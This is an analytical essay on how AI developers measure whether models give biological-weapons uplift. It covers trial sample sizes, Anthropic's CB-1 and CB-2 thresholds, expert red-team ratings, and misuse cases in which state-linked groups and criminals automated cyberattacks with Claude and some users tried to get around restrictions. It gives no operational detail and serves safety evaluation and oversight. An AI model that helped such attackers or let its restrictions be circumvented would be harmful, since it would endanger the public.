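The best person in a small trial is unlikely to be as good as the best person outside it. A random group of 25 people has about a 2.5% chance (1 − 0.999²⁵) of including anyone with one-in-a-thousand ability.

| People using AI | Example | Chance of including a one-in-100 person | Chance of including a one-in-1,000 person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Anthropic's planning trials (approximately) | 9% | 0.9% |
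| 25 | OpenAI's experts with GPT-4 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 77 | Active Site's novices with AI | 54% | 7% |
| 3,000 | None | Almost 100% | 95% |

If one biologist in 100 has the right technical skill, one in ten is exceptionally good at using AI, and the two abilities are unrelated, then one biologist in 1,000 has both, and that person doesn't have to be a genius.

The percentages apply only if researchers pick participants at random from the population that matters. Selective recruitment can help much more than enlarging the group. If a screening test reliably identified the top 1% of biologists, one in ten of those who passed would belong to the top 0.1%, and a group of 25 would have a 93% chance of including at least one of them. A test for the ability that matters is hard to design, though, because nobody has a list of what makes a successful attacker.

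Extrapolating from the scores of ordinary participants doesn't solve the problem, because a bell curve doesn't fit the high scores that matter for expert attackers. On a bell curve, the best of 25 people typically scores about two standard deviations above average, and a one-in-a-thousand person about 3.1. Opus 4's users averaged 63% in the planning trial. With a standard deviation of 13 points, the one-in-a-thousand user would score 103%, which is impossible.

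### Why neither result settles the question

A small trial can make a dangerous model look useless or a useless model look dangerous. As an invented example, take the group sizes from Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial, 12 biologists with the model and 6 without, and suppose that one biologist in 50 can write a workable plan with the model. The model is dangerous if nobody can write such a plan without it, and useless if one in 50 still can.

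| Trial result | If the model is dangerous | If the model is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody writes a workable plan | 78% | 70% |
| Only people with the model do | 22% | 19% |
| At least one person without it does | 0% | 11% |

Even if the model is dangerous, the most likely result is that nobody succeeds, so a null result would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't help rare experts.

A success in the AI arm would also be weak evidence that the model was responsible. It would occur 22% of the time if the model were responsible and 19% of the time if it were useless, a ratio of less than 1.2. A success without the model would be more informative because it would prove that some people don't need AI. Researchers could learn more from a single success by reading the person's conversations with the model, as RAND did with its best team, or by giving the same person a comparable task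 without the model.

A developer can still have good reason to act on a single workable plan, because a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. But the developer shouldn't present the plan as a measurement of uplift.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence now holds back well-resourced teams.

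A trial's average result is suitable evidence for CB-1, but CB-2 depends on whether a capable team could manage without one of a few world-leading specialists.

Anthropic treats its strongest models as having crossed CB-1. In June 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty, citing the model's weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement, badly calibrated technical claims and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It still applied the expanded biology safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5, so the verdict mattered less than it would have if it had automatically determined the safeguards.

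The wording of CB-2 also changed during 2026. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' policies, describes the older version in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* as focused on expert-backed teams with moderate resources. It reports that Anthropic considers the new wording a clarification.

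The change looks more substantial than that. In August, Anthropic said that its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, saying that they might give significant uplift would have come close to admitting that they met the threshold. A model may make an expert team three times as fast without replacing anyone on it.

In the newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) objected on similar grounds, accepting substitution for scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worrying about ignoring other routes. thezvi also expects developers to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and so takes such documents seriously but not literally.

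The new wording also requires a different trial. An ordinary uplift trial suits a threshold based on whether a model helps people. To test whether a model can substitute for a leading specialist, researchers would compare a well-resourced team that has the model but no such specialist with a similar team that has the specialist but no model. Anthropic's crop-protection exercise came closest, since it compared specialists with general biologists, but every pair had the model. In the Mythos 5.1 version, seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model, though these are only their own estimates.

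### Ratings from very few experts

Anthropic's CB-2 judgements depend heavily on expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to produce something dangerous with a model and then assess how much it helped. For Opus 4, the company asked one specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity to do this over two days, and set no fixed threshold. The specialist wrote a report on whether the model would meaningfully help experts develop new biological threats, and found some uplift in at least one place.

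Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was unlikely to help experts to a substantially concerning degree, mainly because the model performed about as well as a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had been far from the threshold. One expert can find a serious problem, and a written report may describe it better than a score would, but this doesn't show how much experts' opinions vary or whether a specialist in another field would have found more.

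Comparing each model with its predecessor can also miss gradual growth. Anthropic worried that a series of small improvements on its creative biology questions could hide that a model had crossed an important threshold. The same could happen in red-teaming. If each of five new models gained 0.2 points on a four-point scale, a small panel of reviewers would probably call each one comparable to the last, although the fifth would be a full point above the starting level.

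Anthropic had a panel of biologists rate the uplift from Mythos 5.1 and published the rating scale. A 0 meant nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 2 meant saving an expert meaningful time, a 3 meant help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer. The median rating was 2, and the biologists who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower.

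Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. Their average would be 2, a rating none of them gave. The third chemist may have worked on a harder problem, used the model badly or held it to a higher standard, but we can't tell which from three ratings.

No expert has yet given a model a 4, but this is limited reassurance because so few people have tried. If none of three randomly chosen chemists gives a 4, the result is still compatible at the 95% level with up to 63% of chemists giving one. With ten chemists, the upper limit is 26%.

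The top rating is also hard to award. Reviewers need to know what a world-leading expert would say to recognise an answer at that level, but those who already know may feel that they learned nothing new from the model. In addition, the experts rated scenarios they had developed with the model themselves, so their ratings reflect how well they used it. Unlike the graders in uplift trials, they knew that AI was involved.

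An outside review of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but objected that the decision relied too much on subjective ratings from a small group, possibly fewer than ten experts. It also noted that METR had tested the model for autonomy risks, while no outside body appeared to have checked the chemical and biological findings. The review asked for more experts and an independent assessment.

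The reviewers also criticized one of Anthropic's automated tests, a biological design task for which the company had results from 57 skilled people. They compared the cost of the model's computing allowance with the value of those people's time and estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. The test may therefore have understated what the model could do with a larger computing budget.

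Both the agreement and the objections are reasonable. No public evidence suggests that Mythos 5.1 can replace a world-leading specialist, and several experts independently described the weaknesses that Anthropic cited. But a handful of ratings can't justify much confidence about a model that Anthropic considers close enough to the threshold to need extra safeguards.

### Experts or novices

Developers disagree with some outside experts about whom to watch most closely. In September 2025, Anthropic said that its evaluations focused on whether models could help non-experts produce biological threats. The case for this focus is that novices vastly outnumber experts. If lack of knowledge stops most people who want to carry out an attack, a model that supplies that knowledge could increase the number of capable attackers many times over.

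The case for watching experts is that they are much closer to success. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, reports that specialists see the more immediate risk in organisations that already have the necessary resources. In it, Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, says AI amplifies these organisations' existing expertise but does not remove the need for it.

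The numbers of novices and experts matter less than how many attempts each group makes and how much AI raises each attempt's chance of success. The table uses the invented novice and expert described earlier, who averaged 10 and 2.5 critical failures without AI. It shows how much each person's chance of a flawless protocol increases if AI removes different shares of those failures.

| Share of failures that AI removes | Novice's gain (percentage points) | Expert's gain (percentage points) | Novice attempts that add as many successes as one expert attempt |
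|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.24 | 14 | 58 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 29 | 16 |
| 80% | 13.5 | 52 | 4 |

To add as much danger as experts, novices would have to make 58 attempts for every expert attempt with the weakest model, but only four with the strongest. Both sides could therefore be right at different times, because experts may be the greater worry at first and novices may catch up as models improve.

The figures count successes without weighting them by severity. If an expert's success would do ten times as much damage, accounting for that would make every number in the last column ten times as large. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many attempts either group makes. Sella Nevo of RAND says in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that it is unknown which actor will first try to exploit AI's abilities in biology.

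The example does support testing experts early, because their chance of success rises sharply while the novice's is still close to zero. A programme that tested only novices could report little uplift after experts had already gained a great deal. Testing novices is still necessary because the number of possible attackers could grow very quickly if novices' chances start to rise.

### What skilled groups have done outside trials

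Real attacks avoid some of the weaknesses of trials, since attackers have real motives and their success or failure is visible. Anthropic's misuse cases from 2026 include suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals. The most detailed case involves a suspected Russian espionage group. Anthropic considers the group's activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which researchers link to the Russian state.

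Anthropic found that the group's planning, reconnaissance and live operations covered more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI workflows automated much of the activity, and human operators stepped in mainly to refine them. Anthropic thought the automation let attackers, at least in theory, adapt faster than defenders could respond.

This is good evidence that skilled attackers find AI useful, but it doesn't measure their uplift. Anthropic defines uplift in these cases as the harm people caused with AI beyond what they would have caused without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. The operations were more realistic than trials, but they had no control arm, so the investigators never saw what the same group would have done without Claude. A well-resourced espionage service would presumably have broken into some of the same organisations anyway.

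An earlier case suggests how methods may spread from experts to others. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out autonomous attacks. By September 2026, it had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and noted that publicly available tools now reproduce much of the setup. If the method did spread from experts, an expert's uplift is an early sign of what novices may soon be able to do. But the individuals may have arrived at it independently, since it is an obvious use of agents.

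Anthropic concluded that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its examples include a hacktivist and several criminals who ran campaigns against many victims. It says these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but that is its investigators' judgement, and the cases can't show how many less skilled people tried the same thing and failed. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, and only from activity it detected on its own service. The most skilled attackers may have escaped detection or used other models.

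Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity and matched all of them to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. But the catalogue had no entry for the behaviours that distinguish the highest-risk actors, such as letting AI run an attack from start to finish. The count therefore describes the typical offender much better than the most dangerous one, just as a trial's average describes the typical participant better than the best one.

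The biology cases are harder to interpret. Digi24 reports that Anthropic described five cases in which researchers tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Their scientific training fits Lentzos's concern about existing expertise. But The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries partly because it was unsure of their aims.

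Anthropic treated attempts to get around its restrictions as a warning sign. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, it believes that sophisticated actors exploit the overlap between beneficial and harmful biology to keep "plausible deniability". Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so a suspicious request from a skilled user doesn't prove that the user is an attacker, whereas researchers running a trial know what their participants were trying to do.

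Police in India also investigated an alleged plot by less skilled people, in which a doctor and others had used chatbots to look for information about a toxin. Digi24 reported that it is unclear whether the answers helped them. The Indian case and the five that Anthropic reported cannot show whether experts or novices pose the greater risk, because they include only people who were caught.

### Who publishes individual results

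Readers can check claims about the best participants only if developers publish more than averages. How much they publish varies widely, even between trials by the same organisation.

| Trial or test | Published results for individuals or teams |
|---|---|
| RAND's planning exercise, 2024 | Scores for all 15 teams |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, 2024 | Raw scores, and counts of high scorers at four thresholds |
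| Active Site's laboratory trial, 2026 | Number of people who passed each task |
| Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 planning trials, 2025 | One individual score in the text, 91% |
| Anthropic's PhD protocol trials, 2025–26 | Fewest critical failures in some of the groups |
| Anthropic's red-teaming of Mythos 5.1, 2026 | Every expert's rating, as dots on a chart |

Anthropic's dots are an improvement because they show disagreement among chemists that an average would have hidden. But they show what experts thought of the model, and the scores of its trial participants would be more useful for judging uplift.

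Other developers have published less. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, counted one uplift trial by Anthropic and none by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It presumably considered only recent models, since OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial 18 months earlier. Ho and Berg could find no information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether they had tested for biological risk. A developer that publishes a flawed trial attracts more criticism than one that publishes nothing, which discourages companies from publishing.

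Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed grading rubric could show an attacker which steps matter. Ho and Berg accept this but point out that developers also omit harmless details, such as the highest possible score. Anonymous scores would also be harmless if developers withheld the plans behind them. With those scores, outsiders could choose their own threshold for danger, measure how much participants varied and compare the best participant in each arm.

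Published scores would not remove a developer's incentive to test too gently or report too little. Ho and Berg therefore suggest that evaluations by outside bodies may deserve more trust. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. The Trust had not asked for one by the time The Next Web covered the August report.
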